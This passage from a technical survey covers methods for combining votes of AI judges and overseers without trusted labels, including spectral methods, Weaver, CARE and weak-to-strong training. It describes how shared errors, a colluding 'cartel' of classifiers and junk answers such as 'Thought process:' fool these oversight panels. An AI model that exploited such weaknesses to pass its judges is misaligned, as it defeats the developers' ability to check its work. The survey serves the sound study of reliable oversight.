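(2p(i) − 1)² = m(i,j) × m(i,k) / m(j,k)

The square does not determine whether the overseer is mostly right or mostly wrong. This is the label-swapping problem again, and the usual remedy is to assume that most overseers are right more often than not.

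In the running example, two As agree on 90.5% of items, so m is 0.81. An A and a B agree on 84.4%, so m is 0.688. In a panel of two As and one B, the identity gives 0.81 × 0.688 / 0.688 = 0.81 for each A. The square root is 0.9, which gives the correct accuracy for A, 95.0%. For B, the identity gives 0.688² / 0.81 = 0.584, and its square root gives the correct accuracy, 88.2%.

| Panel | Calculated accuracies | True accuracies |
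|---|---|---|
| Two As and one B | A 95.0%, B 88.2% | A 95.0%, B 88.2% |
| One A and two Bs | A 85.7%, B 98.2% | A 95.0%, B 88.2% |
| One A, one B and the reference labels | A 85.8%, B 98.0%, labels 100.2% | A 95.0%, B 88.2%, labels 90.0% |

With one A and two Bs, the identity goes wrong in the same way as Dawid and Skene's model, because the Bs' shared errors make them agree more often.

The last panel treats the reference labels as a third voter and estimates their accuracy at 100.2%, which is impossible and a sign that an assumption has failed. Dawid and Skene's model would not give this sign, because it can't estimate an accuracy above 100%.

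The sign is easy to miss. B disputes only 18 of the 1,000 labels. If the errors were independent, A would dispute two or three of those 18, but it disputes about one. That difference is too small to be convincing, and even with perfect labels and independent errors, the estimate would exceed 100% about half the time by chance. With two Bs and the labels, there is no sign, because the identity gives 100.0% for the labels and 98.2% for each B.

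### The spectral meta-learner

Most panels have more than three members, and many overseers make more mistakes when one answer is correct than when the other is. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) handles both complications with covariances. The covariance of two overseers' votes is the average product of their votes after subtracting each overseer's average vote. This removes the agreement that arises only because both often vote "yes".

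Let a(i) be overseer i's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, and let d be the share of "yes" items minus the share of "no" items. If errors are conditionally independent, then for any two different overseers

covariance(i,j) = (1 − d²)(2a(i) − 1)(2a(j) − 1)

The covariances of all pairs form a square table. Apart from the common factor, each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Such a table is called a rank-one matrix. Its leading eigenvector is a list with one number per overseer, proportional to 2a(i) − 1, so sorting these numbers ranks the overseers by balanced accuracy.

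The diagonal doesn't fit the pattern, because an overseer's covariance with itself is the variance of its votes. Parisi and colleagues therefore ignore the observed diagonal and work out what it should be from the other entries. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which gives linear equations that a computer can solve quickly.

Their *spectral meta-learner* also uses the eigenvector's entries as voting weights. These approximate the optimal log-odds weights when every overseer is only slightly better than chance, but they underweight a highly accurate one. With symmetric errors, an overseer that is 99% accurate should get 2.1 times the weight of one that is 90% accurate, but it gets only 1.2 times.

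Parisi and colleagues first simulated 100 independent classifiers voting on 600 items, with balanced accuracies between 30% and 80%. The best classifier ranked first at least 80% of the time and in the top five more than 99% of the time. The weighted vote was clearly more accurate than a simple majority.

They then ran 33 machine-learning algorithms on 17 real datasets, for tasks ranging from diagnosing breast cancer to predicting share prices. When errors were nearly independent, the spectral method and Dawid and Skene's approach performed similarly. On two datasets, one of emails and one of songs, many classifiers made identical errors. Even there, Dawid and Skene's procedure did at least as well starting from the spectral verdicts as from the majority vote. That makes the spectral method a good starting point, but it doesn't mean either method removed the shared errors.

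### What if some overseers vote as a bloc?

Parisi and colleagues also tested what happens when a "cartel" of classifiers tries to push the panel towards a target set of answers. The covariances then contain two patterns, one from honest classifiers following the truth and one from cartel members following their target. If the target is unrelated to the truth, the patterns separate completely, and the spectral method gives the cartel no weight as long as the honest pattern is stronger.

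In simulations with a cartel of 20%, the spectral vote was still almost perfect, while the majority vote was far from perfect. Every method failed once the cartel was large enough.

The strength of each pattern depends on how many members it has and how closely they follow it. Each member contributes (2a − 1)², where a is how often an honest classifier matches the true label or a cartel member matches the cartel's target. The simulated cartel members matched their target 70% of the time, so each contributed 0.16. At 98%, each would contribute 0.92, nearly six times as much as an honest classifier with 70% accuracy, and the cartel's pattern could be the stronger one with only fifteen members in a panel of 100.

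Type B overseers resemble a cartel whose target is the reference labels, although nobody is conspiring. They match the labels on 98.2% of items. Because the labels are right on 90% of items, the Bs' votes also largely match the truth, so the method can't simply ignore them. Like Dawid and Skene's model, it ranks the Bs higher when there are two of each type and the As higher when there are three As and two Bs, but even then the As' weights are only 0.5% larger. The method's resistance to a small cartel with an unrelated target therefore offers little reassurance if half the overseers share the labellers' misconception.

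### Estimating sensitivity and specificity separately

Balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish an overseer that passes too many bad answers from one that fails too many good ones. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, show how to estimate the two kinds of error separately. Let μ be an overseer's average vote, and let v be its entry in the eigenvector, scaled to equal √(1 − d²) × (2a − 1). Then

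sensitivity = ½ (1 + μ + v√((1 − d)/(1 + d)))

specificity = ½ (1 − μ + v√((1 + d)/(1 − d)))

The votes give μ and v, so only d is missing. Jaffe and colleagues offer two ways to find it. The first is to take three overseers at a time, again subtract each one's average vote, and average the product of the three results. This average is zero if "yes" and "no" items are equally common, and otherwise it shows how unequal they are. The second is to try many values of d and keep the one that makes the observed votes most probable. The second method was more accurate in simulations, but the proof that it works requires all the overseers to be jointly independent, not just every three of them.

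With both error rates available, Jaffe and colleagues can use the exact log-odds weights. They tested these weights on ten classifiers for distinguishing gamma rays from background noise in telescope data. The new weights beat the spectral meta-learner in all 30 repetitions, by about 2% on average. Both methods were much better than a majority vote.

The method does less well with language models. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI systems checking other models' answers. In seven of ten settings, it chose correct answers less often than a plain average of the scores did. They attribute this to errors that are not conditionally independent.

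### Weak supervision and Weaver

Weak supervision began as a way to produce training data without labelling it all by hand. Developers write many rough rules, such as "an email that mentions a prize is spam", estimate each rule's accuracy largely from how the rules agree, and combine their votes into labels. According to *CARE* (2026), developers have used the method for tasks from classifying text to outlining structures in medical images, and researchers now treat language-model judges as another kind of rough rule.

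The best-known example with overseers is Weaver, which Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. Weaver, which first appeared in 2025, combines 33 "verifiers", a mix of reward models and language-model judges. In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver picked the one it rated most likely to be correct.

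Weaver first turns each verifier's scores into pass or fail verdicts. If a share π of the answers is correct and errors are conditionally independent, the share that both verifier i and verifier j pass is

π × sensitivity(i) × sensitivity(j) + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity(i)) × (1 − specificity(j))

Each verifier's overall pass rate has a similar equation. Weaver searches for the sensitivities and specificities that best fit all these equations, then uses them to calculate the probability that each answer is correct.

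How pairs of verifiers vote together isn't enough to determine π, so Jaffe and colleagues used either groups of three or a likelihood search. Weaver estimates π from labels on about 1% of the questions, which can be as few as five to ten. It also uses these labels to help set the cut-offs between pass and fail.

Some verifiers are poor enough to spoil the estimates, so Weaver drops those with extreme pass rates. If between 20% and 80% of the answers are correct, for example, it drops any verifier that passes fewer than 20% or more than 80%. This raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2% in one test, and from 52.0% to 72.7% on graduate-level science questions. But the filter can't remove a verifier like B in the example from Section 4, whose pass rate of 69.4% looks normal.

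The main results are averages over four benchmarks of maths, science and general knowledge:

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Average score from ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common of the 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

Weaver comes close to a perfect choice, but the table exaggerates how much its weights contribute because it compares Weaver's full set of verifiers with an average of only ten. Lee and colleagues averaged the scores of all the verifiers on the same four benchmarks and got about 82% of the questions right. In their tests, Weaver used labels for 5% of the questions and got about 86% right, only three or four points more. FUSE, which adjusts the cut-offs to make the verdicts look more independent, matched Weaver without any labels.

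Weaver did worse on harder questions. On a selection from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, it chose correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a random choice. On olympiad maths problems it scored 62.1%, and a plain average scored 63.8%. The verifiers there were about equally good and their errors were nearly independent, so unequal weights could improve little on a plain average.

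Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the verifiers' scores had an average correlation of only about 0.03, which they take as a sign of diversity. But it may also mean that many of the verifiers' scores carried little information about which answers were right. Two verifiers that were each right 70% of the time and erred independently would have a correlation of roughly 0.15, because both would usually match the truth.

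### Why answer keys make this an easy test

Weaver benefits from all four benchmarks' answer keys before it estimates any weights. Saad-Falcon and colleagues started with reward models that ranked highly on public leaderboards, then excluded any that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions. This selection makes it much safer to assume that most verifiers are better than random. But a leaderboard ranks models by their agreement with its own labels, so errors in those labels can influence which verifiers are included.

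Answer keys also make the labelled sample accurate and easy to produce. One entry is enough to grade all 100 answers to a question. In one comparison, labelling a sample raised Weaver's average accuracy from 79.0% with a default cut-off to 84.5% with 1% of the data labelled and 87.5% with 5%. Another comparison in the same paper reports 87.5% with only 1% labelled, so it isn't clear how large the sample needs to be.

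Without an answer key, the sample could contain the same errors as the reference labels. In the example from Section 4, 60% of the answers are good but the labellers pass 70%. Suppose the panel consists of one A and two Bs. If π is set to the labellers' 70%, Weaver's equations give each B a sensitivity of 98.3% and a specificity of 98.0%, which look plausible. With the correct value of 60%, they give each B a sensitivity of 105%, which is impossible. About 100 trusted labels would usually be enough to show that an assumption had failed, but not which overseers caused the failure.

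The keys also provide the final score. Maths keys are rarely wrong, so a method that matches them more often is almost certainly more accurate. A closer match with human ratings is weaker evidence of accuracy (see Section 5).

*Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tests Weaver on a task without an answer key. Users described a room or a poster, a model generated layouts, and the users decided which ones matched the description. The paper compares language-model judges with short programs that GPT-5.4 wrote to check the positions of objects. The table shows F1 scores, which fall when a verifier wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects layouts and equal 1 for a perfect verifier.

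| | Rooms: Weaver | Rooms: majority | Posters: Weaver | Posters: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges given layout data | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Judges given an image | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Programs | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Weaver never beat a majority vote of the language-model judges. The panel had only four models, and they often accepted layouts that broke an explicit instruction, such as that all the chairs should face the long side of a dining table. Weaver did beat the majority vote when it combined the programs, but its usual filter wasn't enough, and Zhang and colleagues had to remove poor programs by testing them on about ten layouts that the user had labelled. Those labels were unusually trustworthy because the user decided what counted as a match.

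## Can shared errors be detected and removed without labels?

The methods in the last two sections treat agreement among overseers as evidence of accuracy, so shared errors distort their results. But shared errors also leave traces in the votes. In a panel of two As and two Bs, the As agree with each other on 90.5% of items and with each B on 84.4%. If all errors were independent, those two figures would imply that the Bs agree with each other on 79.2% of items, but they agree on 96.5%. Some of the votes must therefore be correlated for a reason other than the truth, and several methods try to find and correct for that correlation.

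### Looking for groups

*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) assumes that each classifier imperfectly copies its answers from a hidden source. Different sources err independently, but classifiers with the same source repeat its mistakes. The method must infer which classifiers share a source from the votes alone.

When errors are independent, the covariances form a rank-one matrix (see Section 6). In such a matrix, any four classifiers i, j, k and l satisfy

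covariance(i,j) × covariance(k,l) = covariance(i,l) × covariance(k,j)

Shared sources break this rule. For each pair of classifiers i and j, the method sums the absolute difference between the two sides over all choices of k and l. A high total suggests that i and j share a source. The method then groups the classifiers by these scores, keeping the number of groups that best fits the covariances. It applies the spectral meta-learner within each group to reconstruct the source's answers, then again across the sources to estimate the truth.

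Jaffe and colleagues tested this on about a hundred classifiers that laboratories had submitted to a public competition to find cancer mutations in DNA. High scores reliably indicated real dependence. The table gives each method's balanced error (100% minus its balanced accuracy).

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Assuming independence, estimated accuracies | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
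| Assuming independence, true accuracies | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Allowing for groups | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Best single classifier | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

The method that assumes independence did no better when given the true accuracies, so better estimates of accuracy would not have closed the gap. Allowing for groups did help, but on the second dataset the best single classifier was still more accurate, and finding it would have required labels.

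In simulations with 20 classifiers, the method was close to optimal when the dependent group had up to six members, but it often failed to identify larger groups.

The running example shows what can go wrong. If "yes" and "no" items are equally common, the expected scores are:

| Panel | Score for a pair of As | Score for a pair of Bs | Score for an A and a B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four As and two Bs | 0.56 | 3.36 | 0.84 |
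| Two As and two Bs | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Two As and four Bs | 3.36 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

With four As, the score correctly singles out the Bs. With four Bs, it wrongly singles out the As, whose errors are independent. This happens because the score is highest for the pair that departs from the panel's main pattern, and a misconception shared by most of the panel becomes that pattern.

### Letting the votes interact

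Another approach is to model the dependence between each pair of overseers. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists use to describe how neighbouring magnets line up. Let x(j) be 1 if judge j votes "yes" and 0 if it votes "no". When the true label is y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

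exp( sum over j of h(j,y) × x(j) + sum over pairs j, k of W(j,k,y) × x(j) × x(k) )

The number h(j,y) is judge j's own tendency to vote "yes" when the true label is y. The coupling W(j,k,y) is positive if judges j and k tend to vote "yes" together and negative if they tend not to. Setting every coupling to zero gives Dawid and Skene's model, in which the judges' errors are independent.

The most accurate rule under this model compares the probability of the votes under the two possible labels. It answers "yes" when

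b + sum over j of a(j) × x(j) + sum over pairs j, k of c(j,k) × x(j) × x(k) ≥ 0

Here a(j) is the difference between h(j,y) for "yes" items and for "no" items, c(j,k) is the same difference for the couplings, and b is a constant that depends partly on how common "yes" items are. The rule is quadratic because it multiplies pairs of votes. If c(j,k) is negative, two "yes" votes from judges j and k count for less than the sum of their separate weights. If the couplings are the same for both labels, the products cancel, leaving an ordinary weighted vote whose weights still account for the dependence.

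### Why adding judges may not help

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of dependence among judges, a method that assumes independence keeps a fixed excess error no matter how many judges the panel has. Their main theorems concern a model in which all pairs of judges interact equally.

Suppose half the items are truly "yes". On every "no" item, 75% of the judges vote "no". On four-fifths of the "yes" items, 93% of the judges vote "yes", but on the other fifth, 93% vote "no". Each judge is then right about 75% of the time on both kinds of item. A method that assumes the judges err independently treats a 93% vote for "no" as overwhelming evidence, so it gets a fifth of the "yes" items wrong, or 10% of all items. Adding judges makes the method more confident in these wrong answers without correcting them.

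The best rule avoids these errors by using the size of the majority. It can output "yes" whenever more than 85% of the judges agree, in either direction, and "no" otherwise. The rule's error rate falls to zero as the panel grows.

This works because the judges' mistaken consensus looks different from their correct one. If 93% of them also voted "no" on the items where "no" is right, the votes would be the same in both cases and no rule could separate them. Shared misconceptions may often be like this. Two Bs agree on all the mislabelled items and on 96% of the others, so their agreement barely helps identify the items they have misjudged. The theorems show that assuming independence can cause serious errors, but they don't show that a better model can always recover the truth.

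The best rule also requires knowing the couplings, which developers have to estimate from the votes. By the count in Section 5, a model of four judges with separate couplings for each label has 21 unknowns, but the votes provide only 15 independent frequencies. With five judges there are 31 of each, so the full model needs at least five, and even then a unique solution isn't guaranteed.

Balasubramanian and colleagues used expectation-maximisation to estimate the couplings for six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was correct. The table gives average accuracy over 20 trials.

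| | Passages | Comments | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Same couplings for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Separate couplings for each label | 90% | 79% | 68% |

The gains are large, and they are most convincing for the summaries. About half of the summaries contained planted factual errors, so their labels are probably reliable. Annotators' votes decided which comments counted as toxic, so that test has the validation problem described in Section 5. The researchers also tuned the methods' settings by hand for the best performance, which presumably meant checking them against labels.

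### Separating quality from length

Several overseers may also mistake the same features, such as length or confident style, for quality. *CARE* calls these features confounders and tries to separate their effect on scores from that of quality.

The method starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix, called the precision matrix. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a zero in this matrix means that two judges' scores are unrelated once all the other judges' scores are known. A hidden factor fills the matrix with non-zero entries because it links every pair of judges it affects. The method therefore splits the precision matrix into two parts:

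precision matrix = S − L

S is sparse, so most of its entries are zero, and the rest represent direct links between particular judges. L has low rank, so a few hidden factors account for all of it. The computation searches for the S and L that best fit the data, with a penalty for each additional link or factor. Each factor in L has a loading for each judge, which measures how strongly the factor affects that judge's scores.

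One version of the method stops there and treats one of the factors as quality. It has to assume that the factors affect the judges in clearly different ways, because certain mixtures of the real factors would produce the same covariances.

The other version avoids this by using three-way comparisons. It first uses S to divide the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between them. For every choice of one judge from each group, it then multiplies the three judges' scores for each item and averages the product over all items. These averages form a three-dimensional table, or tensor. With one confounder, such as length, there are four kinds of item: good and long, good and short, bad and long, and bad and short. Under certain conditions, there is only one way to decompose the tensor into four parts, one for each kind of item. Each part gives the judges' average scores for that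 kind and how common it is. The method uses these values to calculate the probability that any given item is good.

In a simulation with 12 judges, choosing the groups from S instead of at random reduced the error in the recovered averages more than tenfold.

### How much does CARE improve accuracy?

The researchers tested their method on 12 public datasets with panels of up to 20 small judge models. On the six that used numerical ratings, it had a lower average error than any of the four alternatives. The headline gain of 26.8% comes from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers, where the method had an error of 0.623, compared with 0.851 for a majority vote. But majority voting is a poor way to combine numerical ratings. A plain average had an error of 0.686 on the same dataset, and the method improved on that by only about 9%. Across the six datasets, its error was 5% to 33%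 lower than that of a plain average.

The other six datasets asked for yes-or-no verdicts or preferences, and one of the two versions of *CARE* was the most accurate on five of them. But the versions sometimes differed widely. On one set of human preferences, the three-way version was right 69.5% of the time and the simpler version 54.3%, which was worse than every alternative. Developers without labels would not know which version to use.

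These results also depend on labels, because the researchers chose the settings that performed best on a held-out 15% of each dataset. UltraFeedback's reference scores come partly from GPT-4, so a method could do well there by matching GPT-4's preferences.

A test with fake answers gives cleaner evidence because the answers were wrong by construction. Judges often accept an "answer" that consists only of a phrase such as "Thought process:". A majority vote accepted that phrase 67.4% of the time, and the three-way version never did. For the word "Solution", the majority vote's acceptance rate was 55.8% and the three-way version's was 37.1%, which is still high.

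### Which factor is quality?

After finding the hidden factors, the method has to identify which one is quality. By default it selects the factor that accounts for the most shared variation, on the grounds that quality should affect nearly all judges, while confounders are usually weaker or affect only some judges.

One experiment gives some evidence that shared errors can be detected without labels. The researchers added two crude programs, one of which scored answers largely by length, to a panel of ten language models and two people. Most of the better models had high loadings on the strongest factor (0.80 for the highest), while the programs had low ones. On the next factor, the length-based program had a loading of 0.74 and one small model had 0.60, while most of the others had low loadings. This looks like a successful separation of quality from length. However, the two people had loadings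 of only 0.34 on the strongest factor. Human ratings may simply be noisy, but the factor could also partly reflect tastes that the models share and people don't.

The researchers also used the six rating datasets to test each factor in turn as the measure of quality. The strongest factor always gave the lowest error, but a factor that mixed quality with length could give the same result if the human raters also favoured long answers.

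The default rule fails if a shared error affects the scores more than quality does. The researchers showed this in a simulation with 36 scores per item, 24 of which depended only on a confounder and nine only on quality. As the confounder grew stronger, the simpler version of *CARE* fell to chance. The three-way version stayed accurate, but the researchers had specified how to group the scores and had used a small validation set to identify which parts of the decomposition represented high quality.

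For cases like this, the paper suggests a small anchor set of human ratings. Choosing among a handful of factors takes far fewer labels than estimating every judge's accuracy. But if developers drew the anchor set from the reference labels in the running example, it would favour the factor that the Bs follow.

The paper's other suggestion, which needs no labels, is to prefer a factor that affects the competent judges about equally and reject one that affects only a few. This would exclude the length-based program's factor, but not a misconception that every judge shared.

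### One set of votes, two explanations

The difficulty of choosing the right factor is part of a more general limit. For the panel of two As and two Bs, a model that assumes independence ranks the Bs higher (Section 5). A model that allows shared errors gives no basis for ranking either pair higher, because two opposite explanations fit the votes exactly.

Suppose the labellers were right about the 100 "mislabelled" items after all. The votes don't change, but the As are now the ones who share an error:

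| | The Bs share an error | The As share an error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each A | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy of each B | 88.2% | 98.2% |
| Items both As get wrong | 2.5 (2.5 if independent) | 92.5 (19.6 if independent) |
| Items both Bs get wrong | 100.4 (13.9 if independent) | 0.4 (0.3 if independent) |

In each case, one pair errs almost independently and the other shares many errors, so neither explanation is noticeably simpler. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not help, because both explanations predict the same votes on every item.

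The model used by Jaffe and colleagues leads to the same conclusion in a different way. If the As share one source and the Bs share another, combining the sources is a problem with only two raters, and votes from two raters can't determine their accuracies.

The ambiguity remains even if more overseers answer A. If ten answer A and two answer B, the two could share an error, or the ten could. The first is more likely only if widely shared errors are rarer than narrowly shared ones, which is doubtful for language models because their errors are correlated even across developers. Another overseer answering A would help only if developers had reason to believe that its errors were unrelated to those of the other ten.

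A small amount of outside information can settle the question, though. Both As disagree with both Bs on about 93 items. If the Bs share an error, the As are right on about 98% of these items, and if the As share one, the As are right on almost none. One trusted label on any of these items would therefore nearly always show which explanation is correct. In real panels, each side may be right about some kinds of item, so developers would need more than one such label.

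### What can the votes rule out?

Some conclusions need no assumptions about how errors are related. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) lists every combination of results logically consistent with the votes and checks whether any meets a required standard.

Suppose two judges disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no items. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of those 20, so together they made at least 20 errors. At least one of them therefore made 10 or more, which means they can't both be more than 90% accurate.

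The complete list is easy to write down. Let x be the number of disputed items that the first judge gets right, and s the number of the other 80 items that both get right. Then

accuracy of first judge = (s + x)%

accuracy of second judge = (s + 20 − x)%

Since x can be any whole number from 0 to 20 and s any whole number from 0 to 80, there are 21 × 81 = 1,701 possibilities. They include 90% for both judges, 100% for one and 80% for the other, and 10% for both. None has both judges above 90%.

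If a developer requires every judge to be more than 90% accurate, these votes set off the alarm. The alarm is never false, because it goes off only when at least one judge would fail the requirement under every possible answer key, but it doesn't identify which judge is at fault.

An alarm can work from each judge's vote totals, without item-by-item votes. Suppose each judge must be right on more than half of the truly "yes" items and more than half of the truly "no" items. Out of 100 items, the first judge says "yes" to 80 and the second to only 20. The first judge has only 20 "no" votes, so it can meet the standard only if fewer than 40 items are truly "no". The second has only 20 "yes" votes, so it needs fewer than 40 items to be truly "yes". Both can't be true, because every item is one or the other, so at least one judge falls short.

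*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies the method to 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors had each judged which answer was better or whether the two were tied. Based on the verdicts listed in the paper, they disagreed on 11 pairs, so at least one of the two judges got no more than 19 of the 25 right. Measured against the majority view of other human experts, GPT-4 was right on 12 and the authors on 14. The logical limit is correct but loose, because it counts only the errors that disagreement reveals.

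The method assumes that each item has a right answer. If the question is a matter of taste, the alarm may only mean that no answer key exists.

### Why shared errors raise no alarm

If two judges agree on all 100 items, they must be equally accurate, but their accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. The same is true of a panel of any size, so items that every overseer gets wrong in the same way can never contribute to an alarm.

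Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, suggests treating a doubtful answer key as one more judge. In the running example, suppose developers require more than 95% accuracy from both the overseer and the reference labels. If the overseer is an A, it disagrees with the labels on about 140 items, too many for both to meet the requirement, so the alarm sounds. The alarm is correct, because 10% of the labels are wrong, but a developer who trusts the labels will blame A. If the overseer is a B, it disagrees with the labels on only 18 items, so the alarm doesn't sound, although both B and the labels fall well short of 95%. Adding a second B doesn't set off the alarm either, because the two Bs disagree on about 35 items, which rules out only that both are more than about 98.2% accurate.

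## Can a strong model learn past faulty labels, or do without them?

If every overseer makes the same error, no analysis of their votes can reveal it. But a strong model may have learned the right answer from its training text, even if its labellers would mark it wrong. Researchers have tried to elicit such answers by training the model on faulty labels, hoping it will learn the task without the mistakes, by training it only on items with reliable labels, and by searching without labels for the answers that fit together best.

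### Training on a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small language model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained it on true labels, had it label new items, and then trained a much larger "student" model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on true labels. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

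PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − supervisor's accuracy)

A student that is no better than its supervisor scores 0%, and one that matches a student trained on true labels scores 100%. In the running example, the supervisor is the set of reference labels, which are 90% accurate. If training on true labels would give 98% accuracy, a student like type A would recover 63% of the gap. A student like type B would score −23%, because it would be less accurate than the labels it learned from.

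With models from the GPT-4 family, students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the task closest to an overseer's job.

Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. This raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes a related step, retraining the student on the items it is most confident about. Both methods rely on the student's confident predictions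 being right, so they will strengthen the labellers' misconception if the student is confident in it.

### When does the student copy the mistakes?

Without the confidence term, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and advises against training the student for too long. But choosing the best moment to stop requires true labels. On language tasks, using true labels to decide when to stop gave a PGR 10 points higher than using the supervisor's labels.

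Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This is encouraging, but it may only mean that small models' errors are hard to predict from large models' features. To test how much the kind of error matters, Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's internal features for science questions. Some supervisors used only a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce their errors exactly, and it was barely more accurate than they were. When the researchers instead flipped labels at random to match those supervisors' accuracy, the student was far more accurate than its labels.

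In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's verdict into every question, which made copying trivial. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% without the confidence term, and from around 80% to 4.6% with it. Human misconceptions may be closer to this case than to random noise, because language models learn from large amounts of text that expresses them. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have ready-made representations of human behaviour, which would make human errors easier to imitate.

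Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the point mathematically for a simple kind of student, a linear model fitted to fixed features. They measure error by squared difference and split the supervisor's error into a part C, which the student can represent, and a part F, which it can't. If A is the error the student would have even with true labels, then

supervisor's error = C + F

student's error = C + A

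The student filters out F but inherits all of C, so it beats its supervisor only if F is larger than A. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5, and the student's error is 6 if it can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error and 3 if it can't. A rule such as "right under American guidelines" is easy for a language model to represent, so the labellers' misconception belongs to C.

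Other studies look at how much the student and supervisor differ. Goel and colleagues asked how a student with 60% accuracy, trained by a supervisor with 70%, could reach 75%. They proposed that the two models had learned different things, and tested this on 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite the results as evidence that gains depend on this difference as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a known inequality under which the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least roughly the amount they disagree. The inequality often depends on the assumption that the student can represent the truth, and disagreement alone does not guarantee that the student is more accurate. Type B, for example, disagrees with 18 of the reference labels and is wrong about all 18.

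### Choosing which labels to learn from

If the student can't filter out the errors, developers could try to remove them before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal activations whether the supervisor's answer was correct. They then trained the student only on the answers this network rated most likely to be correct. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions.

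| | Student: OLMo2-13B | Student: Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Trained on randomly chosen supervisor labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Trained on trusted supervisor labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Trained on true labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

The filter's results came very close to those with true labels, but it had learned what a correct answer looks like from another benchmark's answer key. It worked on new benchmarks in the same format but did worse when the type of task changed. A filter trained on labels that contained the labellers' misconception would learn to keep the answers it should remove.

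Weights can also come from the student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used a supervisor trained on clear photographs to label distorted ones for a student. The student ended up less accurate than its supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of distortion. Their alternative, RAVEN, uses several supervisors. It first trains the student on items where all the supervisors agree, then alternates between fitting the student to the supervisors' weighted labels and adjusting the weights to fit the student's predictions.

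RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without seeing any true labels. On three image datasets that differed from the supervisors' training data, ordinary students were right 46.8% of the time on average, students of an equally weighted panel of supervisors 49.7%, and RAVEN's students 51.5%. Students trained on true labels were right 81.2% of the time, so most of the gap remained.

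The supervisors in the main experiments differed only in their random starting points, and RAVEN does not protect against mistakes they share. In the running example, one A and two Bs agree on about five of the 100 mislabelled items, and they are wrong on all of those. The first stage of training would therefore give the student no correct example of that kind.

In general, unlabelled data can't determine the best weights for the supervisors, for much the same reason that votes alone couldn't rank the overseers in Section 7. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same items, the same supervisors' labels and the same resulting students. In one, the best weights for the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8, and in the other they are reversed.

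### Training only where the labels are reliable

Easy-to-hard generalization avoids faulty labels by training the model only on items that people can judge reliably, in the hope that what it learns will carry over to harder items.

Chess puzzles come with difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues could train models on easy puzzles with correct solutions and test them on harder ones. Average performance improved, but on the hardest puzzles the models did about as well as they had without training, or slightly worse. On language tasks, including harder examples generally raised accuracy even when the total number of examples stayed the same, although large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

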